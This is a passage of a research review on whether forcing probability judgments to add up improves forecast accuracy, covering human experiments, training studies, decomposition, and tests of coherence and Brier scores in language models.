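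Partition dependence doesn't require a forced total. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeats a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses two ways of asking for the probability that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, neither of which includes a list of boxes to fill in. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day may think of two possibilities and start from one half, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday may think of seven days and start from one seventh.

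Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options are grouped also affects how people divide money and choose what to consume. The effect was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart. Grouping may likewise affect experts less when they assign probabilities, but this evidence is only suggestive because dividing money is a different task.

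Repairing free answers doesn't necessarily remove the drift either. In the noise model, with a misreading rate of 15%, the ceasefire judge would on average give 57% to the ceasefire holding and 22% to a breakdown in each of the four quarters, for a total of 145%. Projection subtracts 9 points from each answer, which leaves 48% for holding and 52% in total for a breakdown. These are the same numbers as in the last row of the table, so the forced form and the later repair would be equally wrong.

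*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* looks for a way to reduce the drift, using a model that mixes the support for an event with a prior belief about all the events. In such a model, an analyst can cancel the prior by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose the judge answers separate yes-or-no questions about a breakdown by the end of March and by the end of June. Each answer contains the same 15 points from the prior's equal shares, so the difference between them depends only on the second quarter. It is still too small, at 7 points instead of 10, but it no longer depends on how many other periods a form lists.

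### What a forced total hides

In the noise example, free answers and a forced total led to the same final probabilities, but the free answers added up to 145%, which showed that something was wrong. An analyst who saw that total could drop the five-way list and ask only whether the ceasefire will hold. The judge would then say 57%, which is closer to the considered view of 60%. An analyst who received the forced answers would see a total of 100% and have no reason to ask again. Projection and coherence weighting would not help either, because both depend on contradictions in the answers.

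Adding an option such as "someone else" makes a list complete, but errors in the other answers can distort the probability given to this option. Suppose a judge who could enter any numbers would give three candidates 30%, 25% and 20%, and "someone else" 5%, for a total of 80%. If the form fills in the last box automatically, "someone else" gets 25%, five times what the judge believes. If the first candidate wins, the total squared error rises from 0.595 to 0.655. Projection would instead add 5 percentage points to every answer and lower the error to 0.585.

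A large remainder isn't always a mistake. The judge may have overlooked the outsiders, and the automatic answer would do much better if one of them won. But the analyst can't tell whether the judge meant 25% or just had 25% left over unless the judge has also estimated the outsiders' chances separately.

A form could avoid much of this loss by saving the judge's first answers before asking the judge to make them total 100%. The analyst would then have both the incoherent answers and the judge's own correction, and could project the first answers instead of using that correction.

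### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a form that accepts only coherent answers with free answers made coherent later, while keeping everything else the same. Haran and colleagues compared a complete list with ranges that people stated directly, so the groups answered different questions. Hu and Simmons measured the effect of allocating probabilities, but every group that allocated them had a required total. The turtle experiments used linked sliders and had no group with separate ones.

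Fan and colleagues come closer, because they varied the kind of question and also tested repairing answers afterward. But they compared ratios with direct answers, which differ in how hard they are to give as well as in how they can contradict each other. *An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* compares markets with isolated individuals whose reports the researchers pool. Traders can learn from one another's bets, so a difference in accuracy could have little to do with coherence.

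A direct test would give everyone the same list of possibilities and randomly assign some people to a form that requires their answers to total 100% and others to a form that doesn't. Researchers would then project the unconstrained answers onto coherent ones and compare their Brier scores with those of the constrained answers. A third group would answer the same questions spaced far apart, to show how much of any effect comes from seeing the whole list. The test should also divide the possibilities in several ways, since a single division could favour one method by accident.

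Such a test would have to be fairly large. If judges' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. The researchers would also need to report accuracy before and after pooling the judges' forecasts, because a form that helps each person slightly could still make the combined forecast worse if it pushes everyone's errors in the same direction.

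## Do reminders, feedback and training work better than force?

An hour or less of training in probability can make people's forecasts more accurate, and there is no comparable evidence for answer forms that force the numbers to add up. But the training probably works by changing how people think about a question. The experiments don't establish whether forecasts are more accurate when judges resolve their own contradictions than when projection resolves them.

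### Stated probabilities as noisy readings

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, assume that a judge has a coherent set of underlying probabilities and that each stated probability differs from the underlying one by a random error. An investigator, who may be the same judge in a more reflective mood, uses the stated probabilities to estimate the underlying ones. Surveyors handle measurement error in a similar way. Their measured angles and distances rarely fit together exactly, so they use the rules of geometry to find the positions that fit the measurements best.

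In what Lindley and colleagues call the internal approach, the investigator estimates what the judge really thinks. In the external approach, the investigator treats the judge's numbers as evidence about the event and uses Bayes's theorem to calculate its probability.

Suppose a judge gives 60% to an event and 30% to its opposite. The 30% implies 70% for the event, so the judge has in effect given two answers to the same question. The internal approach is to average them, which gives 65%. The external approach also adjusts for how good the judge is. Suppose the investigator starts at 50% and expects this judge's opinions to centre on 73% for events that happen and 27% for events that don't, with wide variation around both. An opinion of 65% is then more than three times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't, so the investigator ends up at 77%.

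The external approach therefore corrects underconfidence as well as incoherence. This can be valuable, since Mandel and colleagues cite evidence that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and that making them more extreme removed much of the bias. But the investigator needs to know how the judge's opinions relate to what happens, which Lindley and colleagues admit is hard to assess. With the internal approach, the investigator needs to know only the size of the error in each number.

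### Why the less reliable number should move more

The internal approach gives the same answer as projection if every number contains an independent error of the same size. If some numbers are less reliable, it adjusts those more. Lindley and colleagues illustrate this difference in reliability with a coin and a thumbtack. Almost everyone will stick to 50% for the coin landing heads, but they may give very different probabilities that the thumbtack lands on its head, depending on how they think about it.

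For a partition, each number's share of the correction is proportional to its error variance, the square of its typical error. Suppose the ceasefire judge, who gave 60% both to the ceasefire holding and to it breaking down, has studied the reasons it might hold but only guessed at the chance of a breakdown. If the typical errors are 3 and 9 percentage points, the variances are 9 and 81. The breakdown estimate then receives nine tenths of the 20-point correction and falls to 42%, while the estimate for the ceasefire holding falls to 58%. Projection would have moved both to 50%.

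This correction can use knowledge that projection does not use, but it isn't guaranteed to improve the Brier score. The judge has to identify correctly which number is less reliable. The new pair scores better on average than 50% and 50% only if the true chance of the ceasefire holding is above 54%.

Lindley and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the errors in one man's probabilities for five causes of his own death, which totalled 83%. They asked him for a range around each probability and treated wider ranges as a sign of larger errors. They also tried assuming that errors are smaller near 0 and 100%. Under that assumption, adjusting the total to 100% raised his largest probability by 6 points and his smallest by 1, whereas projection would have raised all five by 3.4 points.

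A judge could also skip the calculation and change whichever number they are least sure of. The statistician Leonard Savage thought people already do this to keep the opinions they are sure of. Lindley and colleagues accept that an investigator could often tell judges to resolve their own contradictions. They prefer an explicit model because it shows what information the correction depends on, but they did not test which method is more accurate.

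### Showing judges the contradiction

Judges have to notice a contradiction before they can resolve it. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, gave people a joint probability table, which has a cell for every combination of two events. Here is such a table for the earlier judge, who gave a recession a 30% chance and the government an 80% chance of falling if there is a recession and a 40% chance if there isn't.

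| | Government falls | Government survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 24% | 6% | 30% |
| No recession | 28% | 42% | 70% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

The table makes it easy to see that, if the other numbers are right, this judge's overall probability of 70% that the government falls should be 52%. Moskowitz and Sarin found that the table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers.

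Greater consistency doesn't establish greater accuracy, because the table shows that the estimates conflict but not which are wrong. This judge could remove the contradiction by lowering the 70% to 52%, raising the chance of a recession to 75%, or raising the chance that the government falls without a recession to 66%. These changes imply very different things about the economy and the government. Checking one's answers doesn't necessarily improve them either, as Por's research on paired comparisons found.

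### A short tutorial for intelligence analysts

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) measured both the coherence of probability judgments and their agreement with the correct answer. Forty-three trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school solved eight problems, took a brief tutorial and then solved eight matched problems. Each problem involved a person who belonged to one of two equally large groups, A and B. The trainees learned how common a trait was in each group and whether the person had it. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to A, followed immediately by the probability for B.

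The tutorial taught the trainees to turn percentages into counts of people. If 42 of every 100 people in A smoke and 2 of every 100 in B do, then 42 of the 44 smokers belong to A, so a smoker has a 95% chance of belonging to A. The tutorial also told them that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

Coherence improved, with the average total of the trainees' answers rising from 91% to 99%. Excluding three trainees who at first answered 50% to almost everything, the share whose answers added up to 100% on every problem rose from 54% to 83%. Accuracy also improved, in that answers moved closer to those from Bayes's theorem. But as in the turtle task, the correct answer followed from the numbers in the question, so the result doesn't show that the trainees would forecast real events better.

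Mandel's experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first eight problems. The trainees also judged the two groups one after the other, which makes coherence easier. Everyone learned both the counting method and the rule about opposites, so we can't tell which one helped.

People often confuse the chance that a member of A smokes with the chance that a smoker belongs to A on such problems, which suggests that the counting method mattered more. The table shows what happens to the answers of someone who always makes this mistake. Its four rows use the combinations of numbers in Mandel's problems.

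| Share of A and of B that fits the evidence (also the mistaken answers) | Projection | Dividing by the total | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 2% | 70% and 30% | 95% and 5% | 95% and 5% |
| 60% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |
| 80% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| 98% and 58% | 70% and 30% | 63% and 37% | 63% and 37% |

Projection gives 70% and 30% every time because the two mistaken answers are always 40 points apart. A trainee who understands the counting method gets all four right. Dividing by the total also gets them right, but only because the groups are equally large, and an analyst would have to know why the answers were incoherent to choose that repair. The trainees' totals before the tutorial suggest that they made this mistake only some of the time. These averaged 83% on the problems where the mistake would have produced totals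 below 100%, but 99% where it would have produced totals above 100%.

The benefits of such teaching can last. Mandel cites earlier experiments in which people who learned to draw counts did as well five weeks to three months later as they had right after the lesson, while those who learned the formula got worse.

### Training people who forecast real events

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in the US geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In each of four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, it randomly assigned some forecasters to training and compared them with a control group. The training took no more than an hour. The forecasters then spent months answering questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

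In the first year, people trained in probability had average Brier scores 10% better than the control group's. The gains in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. The comparison excluded people who answered 30 questions or fewer, so it applies to forecasters who kept participating.

These gains are similar to the smaller ones from coherentizing individual judges' forecasts, which ranged from 9% to 19%. But coherentizing requires sets of related questions, whereas training can also improve an isolated forecast.

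The project reported changes in accuracy but not in coherence, and little of the training concerned coherence. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the training corrected common biases, encouraged people to look at how often similar events had happened, and taught shortcuts such as averaging several estimates. In the first year, another group was trained to think through scenarios, and its training began with the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%. The scenario group improved by 11%, almost the same as the group trained in probability. If that rule were the main source of the gains, the scenario group should have had a clearer advantage.

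Two other findings suggest that something other than coherence improved accuracy. In the first year, trained forecasters updated their answers more often, which accounted for part of their advantage. In the fourth, forecasts were more accurate when people said they had compared the event with similar past events. People chose when to make these comparisons, so the second finding is only a correlation. Still, updating and comparing both involve learning more about the event.

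The content of training clearly matters, since analysts trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses became neither more coherent nor more accurate.

### Breaking a question into parts

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, asking for a judgment of each part and calculating the overall answer from those judgments. The calculated answer can't contradict the judgments, so a contradiction can appear only if the analyst also asks the original question directly.

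Lindley and colleagues show why making judgments coherent might improve accuracy. In their example, a forecaster gives an energy crisis in the next decade a 70% chance, but also gives it a 50% chance if better solar technology arrives and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving, so the two conditional judgments imply a 65% chance of a crisis. If all three judgments of the crisis contain independent errors of equal size, the 65% has half the error variance of the 70%, because averaging the two conditional judgments partly cancels their errors. Weighting the 65% twice as heavily as the 70% gives about 67%, with a third of the 70%'s error variance.

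However, people are likely to rely on the same considerations in all three judgments, so their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, combining the answers lowers the variance by only a third. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for when decomposition produces less random error than a direct question.

Two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) support the theory. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event, as in the energy example. The combined answers were more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire and more accurate under a squared-error score. Averaging reduced random error and made the answers less extreme.

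Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) found no such benefit with real forecasts in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. Their 36 participants estimated the chance of compound events both directly and in parts. Probabilities calculated from the parts were no closer than the direct estimates to how often the events happened, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

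The type of calculation may also matter. In the energy example, if every part is off by the same amount, the average is off by that amount too. Multiplication can make such an error grow. If five steps each have a 90% chance of succeeding but the judge estimates 80% for each, the judge's combined probability is 33% instead of 59%.

Experiments in which people estimate quantities show that decomposition, or breaking a question into components, can replace one bias with another. In *Divide and conquer* (1993), people estimated almanac-style figures either directly or through their components. Decomposition did not significantly affect the accuracy of their middle estimates or how well their ranges matched the truth. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, while those who used components tended to guess too high.

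*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) suggests when multiplying component estimates is worthwhile. Its reanalysis of two earlier studies found that this improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six others. One would expect this if the components' errors are independent. For example, three components each typically off by a factor of 3 give a product typically off by a factor of about 7. That is far better than a direct guess off by a factor of 100, but worse than one off by a factor of 2.

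These problems concerned quantities, and *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that there is little research on multiplying probabilities to forecast yes-or-no events. A reader commented on that review that people who decompose a question usually spend longer on it. Any improvement might therefore come from the extra time. A control group could spend the same extra time on the original question.

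### Does a second look beat projection?

None of these experiments compares judges' own revisions with projections of their first answers. That would be a harder test than comparing the revisions with the first answers themselves, because projection already removes some of the random error.

The earlier judge, with a belief error of 0.10 and a random error of 0.20, had an expected squared error of 0.05. Projecting this judge's answers for an event and its opposite averages two estimates, which halves the random part from 0.04 to 0.02 and lowers the total to 0.03. If the judge instead rethinks the question, gives a new answer with errors of the same size, and sets the opposite to match, the answers are coherent but the expected squared error is still 0.05. Rethinking beats projection only if it brings the judge closer to the truth or makes the answer much less noisy.

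Asking people the same question again is a poor test, because they remember their earlier answers. Even if they forgot, averaging one person's answers wouldn't correct a mistaken belief behind them. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) therefore distinguish averaging one judge's estimates from averaging those of different judges, who may know different things.

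Some prompts are aimed at the belief itself. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to write down reasons for and against each possible answer. Writing reasons could help someone remember a forgotten fact, even if their first answers were perfectly coherent and nobody mentioned the rules of probability.

To separate these effects, researchers could collect everyone's first answers and then randomly divide the judges into two groups. Judges in one group would see the contradictions in their own answers and decide what to change, while those in the other would spend the same time reconsidering without seeing them. If the first group's revisions were more accurate than both the second group's and the projected first answers, seeing the contradictions would have improved accuracy beyond what either extra thought or the formula achieves.

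## How coherent are language models, and does the way of asking matter?

Language models contradict themselves when related questions come in separate conversations, and in one comparison the worst model did so about a hundred times as badly as the best. Putting related questions in one conversation removed nearly all the contradictions in one model but made little or no difference in others. It is still unclear whether asking the questions together also makes forecasts more accurate.

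The first tests used models that are now obsolete. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that models' probability judgments broke the same rules as people's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that the violations were smaller in larger models. It also cites a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5 broke the rules in 18.8% of its judgments and people in 58.5% of theirs.

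### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar gave models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They split the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as a return in the lowest range, or a return in either of the middle two. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked.

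The researchers did this for 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) with 15 models. Including variations on the test, they collected 365,100 answers, of which 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

They measured incoherence as the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting at odds set by the model's probabilities. In the earlier example, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, so an opponent could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

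That was a particularly incoherent set of answers. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar staked, while Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, lost 20 cents. The guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any single answer needed to reach the nearest coherent set, so at least one of Mistral's answers typically had to move by about 20 percentage points.

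Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the 60 past returns and took every probability from that curve would score about 0.205 on average, in the middle of the models' range. Knowledge could therefore improve the scores only slightly, though bad answers could still make them worse.

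Some of the correlation is also automatic. When one of 14 answers moves by 20 percentage points, projection improves the Brier score by at least 0.2² / 14, or about 0.003, which is roughly 15% of the gap between the best and worst models. In addition, some models' training data extended past the dates in the test. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be coherent and accurate without being good at forecasting.

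Incoherence increased when questions linked two stocks or several days. It was also three to four times as high when GPT-OSS-120B forecast a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. Nobody can calculate Brier scores for those forecasts yet.

### Asking about everything at once

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the next day's return. This is the closest thing to a test of nudges on a language model, because the model could still give incoherent answers.

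| Change to the question | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost none left |
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself and start from those proportions | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
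| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most of the seven remarks tested |

When the model answered all 14 questions together, its answers were about as incoherent as rounding alone would make them. The model could use its earlier answers to make the later ones fit. As with a linked slider, the answers can then agree even if the first one is wrong.

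The irrelevant remarks included ones about the user's morning coffee and a phone battery at 70%. Two of the most damaging were a statement of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. A stray number might increase incoherence by pulling every answer toward it. For example, if it pulls every answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, a model that would have given 50% to an event and 50% to its opposite gives 52% to both. The Bayesian Sampler explains human incoherence in a similar way, with one prior expectation affecting every answer.

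Supplying the counts helped but asking the model to count hurt, possibly because the model counted differently in different sessions. For example, if it found 9 of the 60 returns in the lowest range in one session and 12 in another, its starting estimates would be 15% and 20%.

Andrews and Sarkar report Brier scores only for the comparison of 15 models, not for these variations, so we don't know whether asking about all 14 events made the forecasts more accurate or only more coherent. A headline about a company could make a forecast more accurate while making the model's answers less coherent, and a user who judged prompts by coherence alone would leave it out.

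### Joint questions do not always help

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, was equally coherent whether it received related questions together or separately. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. In some items, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked for the probability of each label and of its negation, which should add up to 100%. The sum was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, whether they sent ten related questions in one request or in ten.

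TypeSafe has not published the design of Jev's software, but one possible explanation is that the software answers each question in a request independently. If so, putting questions in the same request helps only when the model can use one answer to produce the next.

The measured incoherence of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B depended heavily on how Li and colleagues obtained its probabilities. They first calculated them from the model's chances of beginning its answer with "yes" or "no". By this method, the totals for a label and its negation missed 100% by an average of 29 points. When the model instead wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average error was 12 points. The errors also tended to go in opposite directions. With the first method, the model rejected both the label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while with written numbers it more often accepted both.

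Jhang found that asking related questions together had a small effect in newer models. The study tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. One item described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club, to drive a long-haul truck, and to do both. The probability of both should be no higher than the probability of driving a truck. The gap between the probability of both and the probability of the less likely trait, measured as the first minus the second, was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the questions were asked in separate calls than when they were asked in one call. Jhang had decided in advance that effects below 5 points were too small to matter much.

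Even these small shifts don't establish that asking the questions together removed contradictions. When the questions were asked separately, Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings already gave having both traits a lower average probability than having the less likely one.

Jhang also tested how the way of asking affects accuracy, using problems that require Bayes's theorem and have a known answer. Four models, mostly smaller ones, missed the correct probability by an average of 5.1 points when they answered directly and 0.8 points when the prompt asked for the arithmetic step by step. More elaborate questions can also make answers worse, since asking for several candidate estimates raised the average error to 7.8 points, and asking for a weight on each candidate raised it to 10.5. As in the turtle task, though, the correct answers followed from the numbers in the questions, so the benefit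 of step-by-step arithmetic may not extend to forecasts of real events.

Another of Jhang's experiments used questions with three options, exactly one of which was correct. Letting the models state all three probabilities without a constraint, then normalising them, reduced the error by less than 2 points. It did not clearly increase how often the models gave the correct option the highest probability. This gives weak support to correcting unconstrained answers afterwards.

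### Near-perfect coherence and poor forecasts

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, report almost perfect consistency on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Across 21 models and settings, a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes totalled about 100% in 99.3% to 99.6% of events. The paper also tests cases where one outcome implies another. For example, Bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 can't be more likely than Bitcoin ending it above $200,000. The models' probabilities followed this rule for 90.1% to 99.9% of neighbouring outcomes.

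These scores came from joint questioning, in which a model gave probabilities for all of an event's outcomes in one reply. The prompt also included the market's current prices, which are usually close to coherent. A model could score well by copying the prices or by adjusting its numbers to fit together, so we can't infer from these scores how consistent the same models would be if asked about each outcome in a separate conversation.

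Coherence was also only weakly related to accuracy here. The rank correlation between the ordering score and accuracy, calculated from the published results, was only about 0.24, compared with 0.91 between coherence and accuracy in the stock experiment. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for totals but a Brier score of 0.303, worse than the 0.250 it would have got by answering 50% to every question. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest ordering score but a Brier score of 0.189, among the best.

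We would expect this contrast if asking related questions together let weak forecasters be coherent too, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to that alone. Similarly, in the human experiments, weighting by coherence worked better when related questions were far apart.

### Does a contradiction survive rewording?

A model may contradict itself because its answers vary with the wording of the question, or because its judgments are inconsistent however the question is worded. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used the law of total probability to separate these causes in seven models.

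In one item, several sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to work out from their records which are which. The correct probability that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for the overall chance and for each part in separate calls, then compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts.

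Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50% and less near 0% or 100%.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate the causes. Averaging over the wordings removes the contradiction if the direct answer is 10 points above the calculated one under the first wording, equal to it under the second and 10 points below it under the third. The contradiction remains if the direct answer is 7 points higher under all three.

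The last column of the table covers only cases in which the two answers differed by more than 0.5.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap | Calculated answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | only 2 cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | only 4 cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 50% |
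| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 28% |

Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging over several wordings should therefore help GLM more. The estimates of the persistent gaps are uncertain because each model had only 83 comparisons. The persistent gaps were clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small.

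Repeating a question in the same words is a weaker test. For 95% of the stock questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times, so averaging the repeats hardly improved its coherence. A user who saw such stable answers might wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter.

The gaps almost disappeared when the problem stated every number and had a simple structure. They were largest when the problem used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Real forecasts usually resemble these harder problems, because nobody supplies the numbers.

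Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used only 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wordings that led to longer reasoning didn't produce larger or smaller gaps.

### A contradiction does not reveal which answer is wrong

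A large gap was a useful sign that the direct answer was likely to be inaccurate. Within each of the seven models, gap size and the direct answer's error had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was below 0.1.

Part of this link is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one of them must be wrong. A large gap is still a useful warning because we can measure it without knowing the correct answer. But a small gap doesn't rule out errors that both answers share. Even when the gap was below 0.1, the average error was between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

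A user also can't tell from the gap which answer to keep. When the direct and calculated answers clearly disagreed, the calculated one was closer to the truth in 16 of 25 cases for Gemini but only 9 of 32 for Haiku. The result for Gemini alone could easily be chance, but the difference between the two models probably isn't. Always choosing the calculated answer over the direct one would therefore tend to help Gemini and hurt Haiku.

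Across all cases, including those with small gaps, the calculated answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Using it every time would have reduced the average error by at most 0.07 for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and increased it for the other four models. A user could find out which answer to prefer by testing the model on similar questions with known answers. Without such a test, a user who sees a large gap has reason to investigate but can't tell which way to correct it.

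In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) found a much larger difference between two models that classify short texts, Jev and the small open model Laya. Each model chose directly among specific labels. Each also gave probabilities for broad categories and for the labels within each category, which Joy multiplied to get a second set of answers. The test used 2,500 texts from three datasets and 72,000 questions in all.

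| Dataset | Jev, direct | Jev, calculated | Laya, direct | Laya, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TREC) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Customer requests (CLINC150) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| Voice-assistant requests (MASSIVE) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The table shows how often each method chose the correct label. Going through the categories lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on every dataset. Laya may have struggled with the long lists in the direct questions, which had up to 150 options. In a smaller check, reordering the options changed its direct answer more than 60% of the time. The questions about labels within a category had much shorter lists, but they were also worded differently, so the experiment doesn't show that list length caused the improvement.

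One of Jev's mistakes came from how the dataset defines its categories. Asked directly for the label of a request to help pay an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 100%. Asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" 0%. An electricity bill is a utility bill in ordinary English, but the dataset files "pay bill" under banking and uses "utility" for tools such as the calculator. The calculated probability of the correct label was therefore zero. Jev's two answers conflict only under the dataset's definitions, and enforcing those definitions replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

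## Do language models forecast better when their answers are made consistent?

Making a language model's answers consistent does little by itself to improve its forecasts. In the most detailed test so far, moving the answers to the nearest coherent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while averaging ten runs of the same question improved it by 6.6%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind several related forecasts improved the score by 9.3%, but it did just as well when it was trained without a reward for consistency.

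### Scoring forecasters before the outcomes are known

Researchers can't calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2028 until the outcome is known, but they can count contradictions among a model's forecasts immediately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use these contradictions to tell which models forecast well.

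They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The outcomes were known but too recent to be in the tested models' training data. GPT-4o combined the questions into related groups. For example, from a question about A and another about B, it could write new questions about whether both happen, whether either happens, and whether B happens if A does. Further automated steps removed odd pairings and questions that lacked the intended logical relation. They then had each forecaster answer every question in a separate call and used ten checks to compare the answers.

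The size of a contradiction is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and follow a logarithmic rule. For a probability *p* for an event and *q* for its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the smallest contradiction that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. The ceasefire judge's answers of 60% and 60% score 0.04. Answers of 89% and 1% miss a total of 100% by ten points, just as 50% and 60% do, but they score 0.057 because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is very different from the 1% chance in the second. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would treat these two pairs as equally incoherent.

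The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the average size of some contradictions and the Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule checked | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
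| Chance of A or B = chance of A + chance of B without A | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Opposites sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A whole equals its weighted parts | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring contradictions) and the only one above 0.9. There were also at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. With so few, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. Still, the combined score correlated with the Brier scores at least about as strongly as the error rate on a general test of knowledge, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

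A forecaster can pass the weak checks by answering 50% to every question. That strategy passes seven of the ten checks, including those on opposites, rewordings and weighted parts. It fails only the first three in the table, which had the highest correlations on the news questions. The pattern is less clear on the questions from forecasting sites, but it suggests that checks are useful when a forecaster can't pass them by hedging.

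### Using related questions to correct a forecast

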